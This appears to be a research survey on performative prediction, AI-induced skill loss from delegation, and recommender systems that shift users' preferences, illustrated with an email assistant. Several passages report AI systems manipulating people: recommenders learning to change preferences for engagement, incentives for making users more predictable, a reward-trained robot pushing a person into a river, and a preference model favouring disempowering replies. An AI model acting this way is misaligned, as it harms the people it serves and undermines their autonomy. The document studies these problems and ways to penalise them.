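In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern claimed that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people would react to them and make them false. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can influence an outcome and still match it. A graph can show the simplest case by plotting how often people delegate against the forecast they are given, with both running from 0 to 100 percent. If the curve has no breaks, it must somewhere meet the diagonal where behaviour and forecast are equal, and a forecast at that point comes true.

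Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows how to find such forecasts efficiently, even when the curve has breaks. His method tracks past errors, chooses each new forecast to offset them, and finally picks at random among the forecasting rules it has used. The forecasts match outcomes on average across many groups of people and many levels of forecast, a property called multicalibration. He notes that someone who saw only the resulting data might conclude that the forecaster had no influence and was "just a great predictor".

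He also shows that such a forecast may be of little use. In his example, people do almost exactly what the forecaster predicts. If the forecast is 50 percent or less, the event happens one percentage point more often than predicted, and if it is higher, one point less often. A forecaster who switches at random between 50 percent and slightly more is calibrated to within any chosen margin, but the squared error is about 1/4, the same as for predicting a coin toss. Forecasting 100 percent would make the event happen 99 percent of the time, for an error of only 0.01, and forecasting 0 percent would do equally well. If the event were delegating an email, nearly everybody would delegate under the 100 percent forecast and almost nobody under the 0 percent forecast, and accuracy alone would give the company no reason to prefer either.

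To measure its own influence, a company has to compare what happens under different forecasts. Hardt shows that its retraining history sometimes already contains this comparison. In the delegation example, the first three values of θ were 0, 0.1 and 0.13. θ therefore changed by 0.1 and then by 0.03, and dividing the second change by the first gives ε, which is 0.3. The company can then subtract the feedback to recover μ, and with it the 60 percent that the +1 users delegated at the start.

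The method stops working once retraining has settled, because there are no more changes to divide, so a company that deletes its early models and data loses the evidence. It also depends on nothing else changing. Chiatti and colleagues saw people's choices drift within a single session even though no system was adapting to them, and drift like that would distort the ratio.

The company could also easily miss a change of 0.03 by chance, because with 1,000 decisions per round, each estimate of θ has a standard error of roughly 0.015. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that such errors carry over into later rounds. If the company overestimates θ by accident, it deploys forecasts that are too extreme, and users' responses to them carry part of the error into the next batch of data. In a linear example like the email one, this eventually makes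 the true standard error 5 percent larger than the usual formula gives when ε is 0.3, and 2.3 times as large when ε is 0.9.

Gao and colleagues derive corrected confidence regions and test them on simulated data, on an education example that uses some real data, and on a system that routes requests among language models and learns from the responses it chose to sample. In all three, conventional regions could contain the stable point much less often than they should. A company that used the standard formulas could therefore be confident in a wrong estimate of where its users will end up.

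An inaccurate forecast can influence people less than an accurate one. Hardt studies training with a penalty that pulls forecasts towards a neutral value. In the delegation example, a penalty of 0.3 makes θ settle at 0.1, so the company forecasts 60 percent for the +1 users while they delegate 63. This forecast moves people by 3 points, compared with 4.3 for an accurate one, although a critic could fairly call the model miscalibrated.

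### Populations with memory

The basic framework assumes that people respond only to the current model, unaffected by earlier ones, so restoring last year's model would immediately restore last year's behaviour. That assumption is a bad fit for somebody who has taken on more clients, or who hasn't written a difficult email in a year.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition map, which takes the new model and the population's current state and gives the next state. In one version, the population's behaviour is a weighted average of what it did in the last round and what it would do in response to the current model if it had no memory. In another, some groups respond to the current model and others to models from several rounds ago, perhaps because they hear about changes later. The counterpart of a stable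 model is a stable pair of model and population state, in which the population has stopped changing in response to the model and retraining would leave the model unchanged.

Suppose the company retrains the email model every month, and each month's behaviour is 80 percent carried over from the month before and 20 percent a response to the current model. The +1 users start at 60 percent and go to 60.6, 61.1 and 61.6. They reach 63.6 after a year and eventually approach 64.3 percent, as before. A one-month trial would detect only 0.6 of the eventual 4.3-point rise, so the company might reasonably conclude that its forecasts hardly affect anybody.

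Memory can also stop retraining from converging. Brown and colleagues prove convergence under a stricter condition than the one for populations without memory. For squared error, the limit on sensitivity falls from 1 to 1/2, and they give an example with sensitivity above 1/2 that fails to converge. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The email example doesn't meet it, because so much behaviour carries over, but retraining still converges.

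These results cover effects that fade over time, but not permanent ones. Brown and colleagues assume that if a company keeps any one model in place for long enough, the population ends up in the same state regardless of what came before. In the email example, going back to the neutral model would slowly return the +1 users to 60 percent, but a user who had permanently lost a skill would not return to that level.

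Farina and Perdomo drop this assumption too. They let behaviour depend in any way on the whole history of models, and show that a no-regret algorithm produces a sequence of models that predicts the resulting data at least as well as any single fixed model would have. But this comparison takes the data as given, so if early models permanently changed what users can do, later models score well for predicting the changed behaviour.

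### The forecaster's error and the user's good

Performative risk, as most of this work uses it, measures how wrong the forecaster is, not whether the user is better off, so minimizing it can lead to odd choices. With automatic replies off, the user with two stable forecasts delegates 40 percent of her mail, and the squared error of a correct forecast is 0.24. With them on, she delegates 65 percent and the error is 0.2275, so the optimal choice is to turn them on. If automatic replies had raised her delegation to only 55 percent, the error would have been 0.2475 and the optimal choice would have been to leave them off. In both cases, the optimal choice is the one that puts her delegation rate farther from 50 percent.

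*Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) finds a similar problem among people in a network who respond to predictions about one another. Accuracy and social welfare can conflict, and when influence is strong enough, predictions of several different outcomes can be equally accurate even though people fare better in some than in others. A company that says it is only trying to predict accurately has still chosen among those outcomes. The paper concludes that ignoring the side effects of prediction may do more harm than accounting for them.

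The framework also allows goals other than accuracy. Kim and Perdomo (2022) point out in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* that a loss function can reward a favoured outcome and ignore accuracy altogether. Schools that forecast which students will drop out do so to prevent it, and they should be glad when a student they expected to leave stays. A designer could in principle write the email user's interests into the loss in the same way, or add a penalty for shifting her preferences, as some researchers have done for recommender systems. But someone has to decide what her interests are and find data that measure them, and a company could just as easily choose a loss that rewards its own revenue.

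The theory also summarizes everything that happens to the user in one number, ε. The same increase in delegation gives the same ε whether it happened because she has seen hundreds of good drafts, because she never opened the settings page, or because writing now takes her twice as long.

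## Models of how reliance and skill change together

A model has to track skill directly to separate lost skill from other reasons for delegating. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, by Lingxiao Huang and Nisheeth Vishnoi, presents a model in which delegating changes a person's skill, and her skill changes how much she delegates.

### The two equations

Let s be the user's skill at a task, from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), let p be the share of the work she delegates, and let a be the AI's skill. Skill changes at the rate

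s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − Δps]

The first term in the square brackets is learning, which grows with the share she keeps and practises on, 1 − p, and with how much she still has to learn. The second term is forgetting, which grows with the share she hands over and with the skill she has to lose. Δ (delta) sets the strength of forgetting relative to learning.

The delegated share changes at the rate

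κp(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

Here (1 − s)² is the user's expected error and (1 − a)² is the AI's. She delegates more when the AI's error is smaller than hers and less when it is larger, and κ (kappa) sets how quickly she adjusts. In both equations, the factors in front of the square brackets keep each quantity between 0 and 1 and slow its change near those limits.

Huang and Vishnoi mostly illustrate the model with an AI skill of 0.5, a Δ of 2 and a κ of 3, values they chose rather than measured.

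### One resting point or two

Suppose first that the delegated share, p, never changes. Skill settles where learning and forgetting balance, at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp). A user who always delegates 20 percent ends up with a skill of 0.8/1.2, or about 0.67, and one who always delegates half ends up at 0.33. Starting skill makes no difference unless it was exactly 0 or 1. A user who stops delegating eventually regains all her skill.

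When the delegated share adapts, the user ends up either with a skill of 1, delegating nothing, or with a skill of 0, delegating everything. A more general version replaces 0 with a floor below which skill doesn't fall. Each outcome reinforces itself because the more skilled the user is, the less reason she has to delegate, and the less she delegates, the more she practises.

A third resting point, a saddle, lies between them at a skill of 0.5 and a delegated share of 1/3. The user is as good as the AI there, and her practice exactly offsets her forgetting. This balance is unstable, so almost any disturbance sends her towards one of the two outcomes. A boundary through the saddle separates the combinations of skill and delegation that lead to one outcome from those that lead to the other.

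The boundary rises with skill. In numerical solutions of the equations, it is at a delegated share of about 0.15 for a user with a skill of 0.3 and about 0.62 for a user with a skill of 0.8. Beginners can therefore delegate much less than experts before reaching it.

### How a default can carry a user across

Huang and Vishnoi don't model defaults, but a default that raises the share of tasks a user initially delegates is easy to add. Suppose the email user has a skill of 0.5, the same as her assistant's. She asks for drafts on 30 of her 100 routine messages, which puts her just below the boundary. Learning slightly outweighs forgetting, so her skill slowly rises above the assistant's. She then starts to delegate less and eventually writes her own email.

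Now the company forecasts that she would like automatic replies and turns them on. She stops four in 100, so she delegates 96 percent, far above the boundary. Once her skill falls below the assistant's, she has a good reason to delegate, and the forecast comes true. A much smaller push would have had the same result, because at her level of skill even a 40 percent share leads to full delegation.

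She can end up delegating everything even if she starts out better than the assistant. This happens, for example, if her skill starts at 0.8 and the default moves her delegated share to 96 percent. She notices that the assistant's replies are worse than her own and begins to take work back, but her skill initially falls about ten times as fast as her delegated share.

Restoring the old setting may not bring back the old behaviour either. If the company returns her to 30 percent after her skill has dropped to 0.3, she drifts back to full delegation, because she is still above the boundary, which is about 15 percent at that skill.

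All of this assumes she responds to how well the assistant performs. The model with a fixed share better describes a user who never revises the setting. With the share fixed at 96 percent, she would lose almost all her skill, but she could recover it after somebody changed the default.

### Why better AI enlarges the low-skill region

If the AI's skill rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the saddle moves to a skill of 0.8 and a delegated share of 0.11. Since the boundary rises with skill, it is at most 0.11 for a user with a skill of 0.5. The email user who asked for 30 drafts in 100 would now drift to full delegation without any push from a default. The AI outperforms her over a wider range of skill, so she has to improve much more before she sees a reason to delegate less. Huang and Vishnoi prove that, for any starting point between the extremes, a good enough AI leads to the low-skill outcome.

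However, a more skilled AI also makes full delegation less harmful for as long as the AI is available. A user who delegates everything has an expected error of 0.25 when the AI's skill is 0.5, 0.04 when it is 0.8, and 0.0025 when it is 0.95. The model also assumes that anyone who keeps practising eventually becomes perfect, and so better than any AI. For tasks where people can't catch up, the remaining harms are that the assistant may fail, the user is less able to check its work, and the user loses a skill they may value for its own sake.

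AI failures also give workers a chance to practise. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models firms whose workers take over when AI can't be relied on. It finds that workers need more deliberate involvement to keep their skill as the AI becomes more reliable. When failures are rare, the firm has less need for the skill, but workers also get less practice.

### Gains now, losses later

For example, a user with a skill of 0.4 might delegate 30 percent of her work to an AI with a skill of 0.5. Her expected error drops at once from 0.36 to 0.327. She is above the boundary, so she eventually delegates everything and her error falls to 0.25. Any comparison with her own past makes the AI look successful. But if she had practised without it, her error would have fallen towards zero.

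Huang and Vishnoi prove that a user who starts out less skilled than the AI eventually gets worse results by delegating than she would by practising without it. This holds even if she reaches the high-skill outcome, though the disadvantage then shrinks towards zero. The gains from delegating end no later than the point at which she would have overtaken the AI through practice. If her starting skill is 0.4, overtaking it takes 0.74 of the model's time units when the AI's skill is 0.5, and 5.1 when it is 0.8. A trial of fixed length is therefore more likely to miss the loss when the AI is more skilled, although the model's time unit has no stated length in weeks.

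*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) shows a similar reversal in a model where people choose how much effort to make and effort builds skill. More AI help raises output at every skill level, but it also moves people to lower skill levels, so average output can fall.

### A changed preference or a worse alternative

In the Huang and Vishnoi model, the user's tastes stay the same while her skill changes. She always hands over more work when the AI does it better than she does, so she writes her own email when her skill is 0.7 and delegates it when her skill is 0.3.

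Her wish to delegate still counts as an induced preference shift if she wouldn't have it without the default. But she wants the same things from her correspondence as before, and only her alternative to the assistant has become worse. When she says in a survey that she is better off with automatic replies than without them, she is right, though she may have been better off if nobody had ever turned them on.

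A real user's tastes could change as well. After a year of automatic replies, she might come to find writing tedious, or stop caring whether her messages sound like her. Researchers could test for this by restoring her writing skill and then asking her to make an active choice between writing and delegating. If she goes back to writing, she had been delegating because she had lost the skill. If she still prefers to delegate, her tastes have changed, or she has learned that the assistant is good. Asking her to imagine having the skill would be easier, but people may not accurately predict what they would choose.

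The remedy depends on why she delegates. If she has lost the skill, she needs practice, and probably some protection while she relearns, because turning off the assistant would leave her with slow, poor replies. Better information won't help much, because she already judges her options correctly. If her tastes have changed, practice would restore an ability she doesn't want to use, and anyone proposing a remedy would first have to show that the new taste is a problem.

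*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models lost skill as a barrier to leaving AI but not to adopting it. In the model, people tend to copy colleagues who do better work. If an expert's unaided work is worth 1, a group of experts adopts AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. Once everyone has lost the skill, the group returns to unaided work only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below 0.32. Doubling the speed of relearning raises that threshold to 0.49, which makes a return easier, but changing the speed of forgetting doesn't affect it. This is a reason to help people who are trying to return to unaided work, rather than only slowing the loss of skill in people who still use AI.

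Slower forgetting gives people more time before a temporary offer locks them in. Lambiotte simulated a period in which AI became twice as valuable, for example because of low prices, and then returned to its old value. The population always went back to low use when this period lasted 15 time units, and never did when it lasted 17. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, the threshold is roughly four months, which a generous free trial could last.

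Lock-in may not happen if AI-assisted work loses value as more people use AI. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect on the grounds that AI makes people's work more alike. If this effect is stronger than the effect of lost skill, the population settles at a mixture of users and non-users instead of at one of two extremes. More varied AI output weakens the effect, so an assistant that convincingly imitates each user's style could make widespread delegation harder to reverse.

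### Habits that people can foresee

The user in the Huang and Vishnoi model looks only at current performance. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, the economists Becker and Murphy (1988) consider people who look ahead, and describe addiction as part of a consistent plan to maximize utility over time. In their model, consuming an addictive good now makes a person want more of it later, and she takes this into account when deciding whether to start.

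Their theory also has unstable resting points, from which a small deviation can grow into heavy consumption or shrink to abstinence. It implies that people end strong addictions by quitting abruptly, or going "cold turkey". In the Huang and Vishnoi model, a large cut in delegation can similarly work where a smaller one fails. A user with a skill of 0.3 who cuts her delegated share from 90 to 40 percent stays above the boundary and relapses, but she recovers if she cuts it to 10 percent.

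If the email user is rational in Becker and Murphy's sense, she has already weighed the loss of her writing skill against the time she saves, and there is little case for interfering. *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* notes that other economists model addiction with present bias, which means giving extra weight to today over every later day. A present-biased user sincerely plans to start writing her own email next week, then delegates again when the time comes. She might welcome a setting that holds her to her plan. Both kinds of user could leave the same record of steadily rising delegation.

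In *The Augmentation Trap*, Caosun and Aral (2026) model a forward-looking decision-maker who knows that using AI at work erodes a worker's skill, but may rationally use it anyway because the gains come first. Suppose a worker produces 1 unit per period without AI. With the parameters of one of their illustrations and an AI benefit of 1, the best plan is to use AI for 12.5 percent of the work. Output jumps to 1.11 and then declines to 0.98 as skill erodes. In what Caosun and Aral call an informed tradeoff, the worker ends up less productive than before, but the whole path of output is worth 10.16 at a discount rate of 0.1, compared with 10 for never using AI.

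AI can leave a worker worse off when somebody with a shorter horizon chooses how much she delegates. In the same example, a manager with a discount rate of 0.5 would use AI for 31 percent of the work. At the worker's own rate of 0.1, that path is worth 9.80, which is less than she would have had without AI. A company that sets a delegation default to improve this quarter's usage figures is choosing with a short horizon, as the manager does.

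### Learning from the AI's work

A user might learn by reading the assistant's drafts, which the basic model rules out. Huang and Vishnoi tested this by adding a term that pulls her skill towards the AI's. A pull of strength β moves the low-skill outcome from 0 to βa/(β + Δ). If the AI's skill a is 0.5, Δ is 2 and β is 1, a user who delegates everything keeps a skill of 0.17. Doubling β raises this to 0.25. She still forgets some of what she reads, so she never becomes as good as the AI. The two outcomes and the boundary between them also remain. The added term harms a user who is better than the AI, because it pulls her skill down towards the AI's.

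The two outcomes also appear in versions of the model with random noise, uneven AI performance or AI that improves over time. If users overestimate the AI, more of them end up with low skill. The feedback weakens when the quality of the AI's work depends partly on the user's own skill, for example because she has to give it good instructions, and disappears when quality depends only on that skill.

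### Interventions

Huang and Vishnoi study remedies that work by moving the boundary. One remedy makes delegating less attractive, for example by adding an extra step or rewarding practice. The user then behaves as if the AI were less skilled. For an AI with a skill of 0.8, a delegation penalty of 0.21 (on the same scale as the errors) moves the saddle back to where it is for an AI with a skill of 0.5. The email user who delegates 30 percent would again end up writing her own messages. A default that makes delegation effortless moves the boundary the other way.

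Users could also cut back faster after the AI does badly than they increase their use after it does well. Teachers could penalize AI-written work when they detect it, but a penalty makes little sense for an email assistant that its user has openly chosen. Early practice can put a beginner on the high-skill side of the boundary, so a company that can forecast how much a new user will delegate could use the forecast to start her at a lower share of delegated work.

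These measures add a step that doesn't benefit someone who will never miss the ability to acknowledge receipts. The model can't represent this drawback because it counts only errors.

### Limits of the models

Nobody has fitted the Huang and Vishnoi model to real users. Huang and Vishnoi explain how to fit it, but their worked example uses invented data. A researcher would need to record how much people delegate, how well they do alone and how well the AI does on the same tasks. People choose which messages to write themselves, so the messages they write unaided aren't a fair sample of their skill, and the researcher would have to give them randomly selected tasks to do without AI. Researchers would have reason to doubt the theory if the side of the boundary people started on didn't predict their later unaided performance, or if better AI didn't lower the boundary.

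Representing skill as one number is also a strong simplification. Writing to a client takes tact, knowledge of the client and decent prose, and these may fade at different speeds. A version with two skills still produces the two outcomes, but they are separated by a surface instead of a line. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) divides ability into reasoning about new problems and accumulated knowledge. Under some assumptions, its model has no stable outcome, and the two abilities rise and fall in a repeating cycle. The long-run prediction therefore depends on modelling choices that existing data can't settle.

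The Huang and Vishnoi model also assumes that skill lost through delegation stays lost until practice restores it. In randomized trials reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people did worse on their own after AI help, but Jolakoski and colleagues point out that early studies of AI use do not establish that such a decline persists once the help is gone.

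## Recommender simulations that estimate and penalize preference shifts

Before a company turns on automatic replies, it would help to know how they will change what users want. The models of skill and reliance can't yet predict this for real users. Researchers have tried another approach on recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, posts or products to show people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues use records of past choices to learn how preferences change, then simulate a new system before anyone deploys it. They also train the system to avoid causing preference changes that its designers have no particular reason to trust.

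### Inferring preferences from choices

A recommender shows a user a menu of items, she picks one, and the recommender puts together the next menu. The company sees the menus and choices but not the preferences behind them. Carroll and colleagues represent each item's features as a list of numbers, x, and the user's preferences as a list of the same length, u, which gives how much she likes each feature. The value she gets from an item is u·x, found by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results.

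Working back from choices to preferences requires a choice model, a rule that gives the probability of each choice for a user with given preferences. Carroll and colleagues use a standard one, in which the probability of picking an item is proportional to

(the item's share of the menu) × e^(β u·x)

The more she values an item, the more often she picks it, and β sets how strongly her values affect her choices. If β is 1 and two items are equally common on the menu, she is about 2.7 times as likely to pick the one worth a point more. The researchers assume this rule instead of learning it. If they had to learn both how people choose and how people's preferences change, an unexpected choice could be evidence about either.

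Next, they train a neural network to track preferences. It takes in the menus and choices so far and outputs possible preferences the user may have next, each with a probability. The choice model uses these to predict what she will pick from the next menu, and training adjusts the network until the predictions fit the real picks. They never give the network anyone's actual preferences, which no company has.

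The trained network can then simulate users. The new recommender picks a menu, the computer draws a choice from the network's predictions, and both go into the history for the next round. Repeating this many times shows how preferences would tend to change. This works best if the old records are varied, because a new recommender will produce histories unlike those the network was trained on.

The old recommender has already influenced existing users, so Carroll and colleagues train another version of the network to estimate a user's initial preferences from her later choices. They can then restart the simulation from those preferences and estimate what she would have come to want under a different system. For the email user, this estimate would substitute for the twin whose assistant kept asking first.

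Many other simulations use hand-written rules. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) takes its rules from psychology but does not test them on data from a deployed recommender. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) contrasts this approach with that of Carroll and colleagues, who learn the rules from data. With learned rules, researchers don't have to decide in advance whether seeing more of something makes people like it or tire of it.

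### Safe shifts and the penalty

A simulation can forecast that preferences will change, but designers still have to decide which changes to worry about. Carroll and colleagues ask designers to name some safe shifts, which are changes the designers have decided to trust. They then measure how far a system's effects depart from those shifts, without trying to define bad changes.

Their measure compares two valuations of the same items:

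D = sum over all steps of the average of (u·x − u_safe·x)

Here x is the item the user picks at each step, u is her preferences at that step under the system, and u_safe is what her preferences would have been under the safe shift. If she picks a video worth 0.9 to her now that would have been worth 0.2 to her under the safe shift, that step adds 0.7 to D. A high total means she likes what she is getting mainly because the system has changed her preferences.

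Carroll and colleagues use two baselines for u_safe. One is the user's initial preferences, which they call a very crude choice because it treats every change as suspect. The other is the natural shift, meaning how the user's preferences would have changed without the system's influence. Ideally, the natural shift would be that of a user who could look through all the content and choose freely. Nobody can do that, so they approximate it with a recommender that shows a random selection.

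The training objective starts with the total value under the user's current preferences and subtracts a multiple of D for each baseline. Let C be the total value of her chosen items under current preferences, I their value under initial preferences, and N their value under natural ones. With penalty weights ν₁ and ν₂ (nu), the objective is

C − ν₁(C − I) − ν₂(C − N)

If both weights are one third, this equals (C + I + N)/3, so the system does best when the sum of the three scores is highest. Carroll and colleagues weight the three scores equally in their experiments. They describe the sum as a way to hedge, because nobody knows how heavily to penalize a change in preferences, and current systems in effect don't penalize it at all.

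### Results with simulated users

The researchers needed to know users' true preferences to check the method, so they simulated users. Preferences and items are represented as directions on a circle. An item is worth 1 to a user if it points the same way as her preferences, and −1 if it points the opposite way. Users' preferences start near 130 degrees. At each step, users may move to preferences that they expect the coming menus to satisfy better, although they give most weight to their current ones.

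Carroll and colleagues also made simulated users choose more consistently when their preferences were near 80 degrees, and even more consistently near 270. Consistent users pick what they like more often, so a recommender can raise engagement by moving users' preferences to 270 degrees. Under a random recommender, preferences mostly drift towards 80 instead.

The network learned from a dataset of 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each, a quarter of which the researchers held back for testing. They then compared short-sighted recommenders, which try to maximize only the value of the next choice, with long-horizon ones, which try to maximize the total over the whole sequence. In the first set of results, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, and the researchers scored them using the users' true preferences:

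| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty had the highest engagement. But the items its users enjoyed would have had about zero value to them under their initial preferences, and negative value under the preferences they would have developed with a random recommender.

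The penalty made the long-horizon recommender's choices suit users' initial and natural preferences much better. Carroll and colleagues say engagement fell only slightly, but it fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30 percent, which a company would notice. The penalized systems were also trained on the same sum that the table reports, so the improvement in that sum shows that the training worked, but not that the sum measures what is good for users.

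The penalized long-horizon recommender scored higher on initial preferences (6.21) than on current ones (5.28), so its D for that baseline is −0.93. Because D can be negative, it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. A system can be rewarded for serving people's initial preferences even after those preferences have partly changed.

### When the user model is learned

A company can't read its users' true preferences, so it would have to train and score its recommender with the learned network. Carroll and colleagues tried this for the long-horizon systems:

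| Trained on | Penalty | True sum | Estimated sum | True natural score | Estimated natural score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | No | 6.33 | 8.91 | −1.09 | 2.05 |
| Simulated users | Yes | 16.05 | 14.87 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| Learned network | No | 3.36 | 7.17 | −1.83 | 1.48 |
| Learned network | Yes | 15.52 | 15.15 | 4.43 | 4.41 |

Training against the network worked almost as well as training on the simulated users, with a true sum of 15.52 compared with 16.05. The estimated scores ranked both penalized systems above both unpenalized ones, as the true scores did.

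However, the network greatly overestimated the unpenalized systems' natural scores. Both scores were negative, but the network's estimates were clearly positive. A company that used the estimates to choose between a penalized and an unpenalized system would have chosen correctly. But if it had approved any system with an estimated natural score above zero, it would have approved all four.

The histories also made the network's estimation task easier. In half of them, the recommender chose menus at random from a wide range. In the other half, it showed an even mix of all content 80 percent of the time, which is close to the random recommender whose effects the network later had to estimate. Real companies' records come mostly from systems built to hold people's attention, and may contain little resembling random selection.

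### Incentives and side effects

The short-sighted recommender had no incentive to change what people would want later, but it still shifted their preferences in the same direction as the long-horizon recommender, by a smaller amount. It showed people what they were likely to enjoy, they came to expect more of the same, and their preferences adjusted. Removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences therefore doesn't guarantee that those preferences will stay the same.

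It can also be hard to tell whether a recommender's incentive to shift preferences has been removed. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when a recommender learns to gain accuracy by making people easier to predict. Training that rewards only immediate results usually keeps the system from learning to do this, but a change elsewhere in the training process can cause it to learn this after all.

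They demonstrate this with a game in which a program plays against its own past self. Cooperating lowers the program's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. A program that maximizes only its current score should never cooperate, and under ordinary training the programs almost never did. The researchers then trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many of the programs now cooperated, although each was still learning to maximize only its current score. Programs that had cooperated in the previous round were receiving the extra point when the researchers compared scores, so they were more likely to be copied.

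In a simulated news recommender, the same copying procedure made predictions more accurate and also made readers' interests drift sooner and further. Product teams do something similar by hand when they run several versions of an assistant and keep the one with the best usage figures after three months. Even if each version were optimised only for immediate results, this selection would favour one that had made its users dependent.

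Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving each program to a different environment at every step, so that it couldn't benefit from changes it had made. The method mostly worked in the simple games but not in the news simulation.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a more direct way to remove the incentive. Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. In their example, a robot is fetching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person standing next to a river is blocking the short path. A robot trained in the ordinary way pushes the person into the river. Farquhar and colleagues instead calculate the reward for each action as if the person would stay on the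 path, so pushing earns nothing and the robot takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short path.

For a recommender, the delicate part is users' preferences. The designer calculates the reward as if the system had not influenced them. To do this, the designer can simulate a default system, apply a rule for how preferences usually change, or hold preferences at their present values. In the news simulation, all three methods slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy.

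Every recommender caused some drift, even a completely random one, because the simulated readers always grew more interested in whatever they saw. Accurate recommenders caused more drift because they repeated topics more often. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is enough only when the delicate part is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm.

Skill at a delegated task probably isn't stable in this sense. In the Huang and Vishnoi model, the more a user delegates, the more she forgets, whatever the assistant's reason for taking on the work. Removing the incentive would stop the assistant from benefiting when she loses skill, but she could still lose it.

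Carroll and colleagues' penalty covers both accidental and deliberate shifts, but a system may then act to keep people's preferences fixed. People also change their minds because of good arguments and evidence, so Krueger and colleagues would often rather give a system no reason to change preferences than a reason to preserve them. Carroll and colleagues agree that a recommender shouldn't actively keep users as they are, which is partly why they don't rely on initial preferences alone.

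Some evidence suggests a related incentive in the training of AI assistants. Developers train assistants partly with preference models, which score replies roughly as human raters would. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) finds that one such model sometimes gave replies that could disempower the user higher scores than replies that would not, perhaps because people like the disempowering replies in the short term. The model did not strongly favor these replies overall, and the test used artificial prompts, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

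### From menus of films to levels of autonomy

A company could apply the method to delegation by replacing the menu of items with the levels of autonomy an assistant offers. The email assistant might wait to be asked, draft a reply and wait for approval, send after an hour unless the user objects, or send at once and report later. The features of each level would include how much work it saves, how much control it leaves the user, and how easily she can undo a mistake. Her history would record which levels the assistant offered, which one it had preselected, and what she did.

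The choice model doesn't account for the effect of the preselected level. Carroll and colleagues assume that people choose according to what they value and how common each item is on the menu. That may be reasonable for films, but people often keep a default they don't much like. Fitting a choice model with no term for the default to the results of the organ donation experiment described earlier would suggest that people who had to opt in mildly disliked donating and people who had to opt out strongly favoured it.

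The same mistake is easy to reproduce for email. Suppose there are two settings, "ask first" and "send automatically", and β is 1. The user values asking first by half a point more, and whichever setting is the default gets an extra pull of 2 points. Her true preference never changes:

| Default | Probability that she ends up with automatic sending | Preference inferred if the model ignores the default |
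|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 0.5 points for asking first |
| Ask first | 8% | 2.5 points for asking first |
| Send automatically | 82% | 1.5 points for automatic sending |

If the company switches the default from asking to sending, the faulty model records a 4-point swing in her preferences when there was none, because it counts her inertia as a preference. If automatic sending had been the default from the start, the model would make the opposite mistake. It would treat automatic sending as her initial preference, and that default would seem to suit her perfectly.

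Carroll and colleagues found that their estimates held up fairly well with a somewhat inaccurate choice model, and that a worse choice model predicted choices less well. Poor predictions could therefore reveal a bad choice model, but not if every user had the same default. A preference of 1.5 points for automatic sending with no pull predicts the same choices as a preference of half a point for asking with a pull of 2 toward automatic sending. To tell these apart, the company would have to vary the default at random or sometimes make users choose without one. Even then, the pull might grow as a user stops reading the requests, and a model with a fixed pull would wrongly attribute the change to a stronger preference for the default.

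The natural baseline also needs a new definition. A random film wastes an evening at worst, but an assistant that picked its level of autonomy at random might send a client something she can't take back. The company could randomize only among reversible actions, or use an assistant that always asks first. These would give different baselines, because an assistant with a randomly chosen level of autonomy would still take over some of her work, so she would get less practice.

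### An eager and a restrained default

Suppose the company has solved these problems and estimates the value per message of two possible defaults. The eager one sends most routine replies by itself, and the restrained one sends only acknowledgements. The numbers are invented:

| Default | Preferences it produces | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0 |
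| Restrained | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

The eager default scores six times as high as the restrained one when each is judged by the preferences it produces. Users who have lived with the eager default like it a lot, but they would have disliked it at the start and would still dislike it if the assistant had not influenced them. If the scores from these three sets of preferences are weighted equally, the restrained default scores higher overall.

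The result depends on how much weight the company gives the two baselines. If current preferences count fully and each baseline has a weight below about 0.61, the eager default wins. Errors in the user model can also change the ranking. If the model estimated the eager default's natural score at 0.1 instead of −0.1, its sum would rise to 0.2 and it would win. Carroll and colleagues' network erred in this direction for both of the unpenalized long-horizon systems.

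The initial score can also mislead a company once a default has been on for a while. The email user disliked automatic replies when she wrote well and quickly. If she has since lost that skill, a score based on her initial preferences counts in favour of withholding help she now needs. The penalty therefore makes more sense for choosing a default before launch than for deciding how to treat people already changed by an earlier default.

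### Limits and later tests

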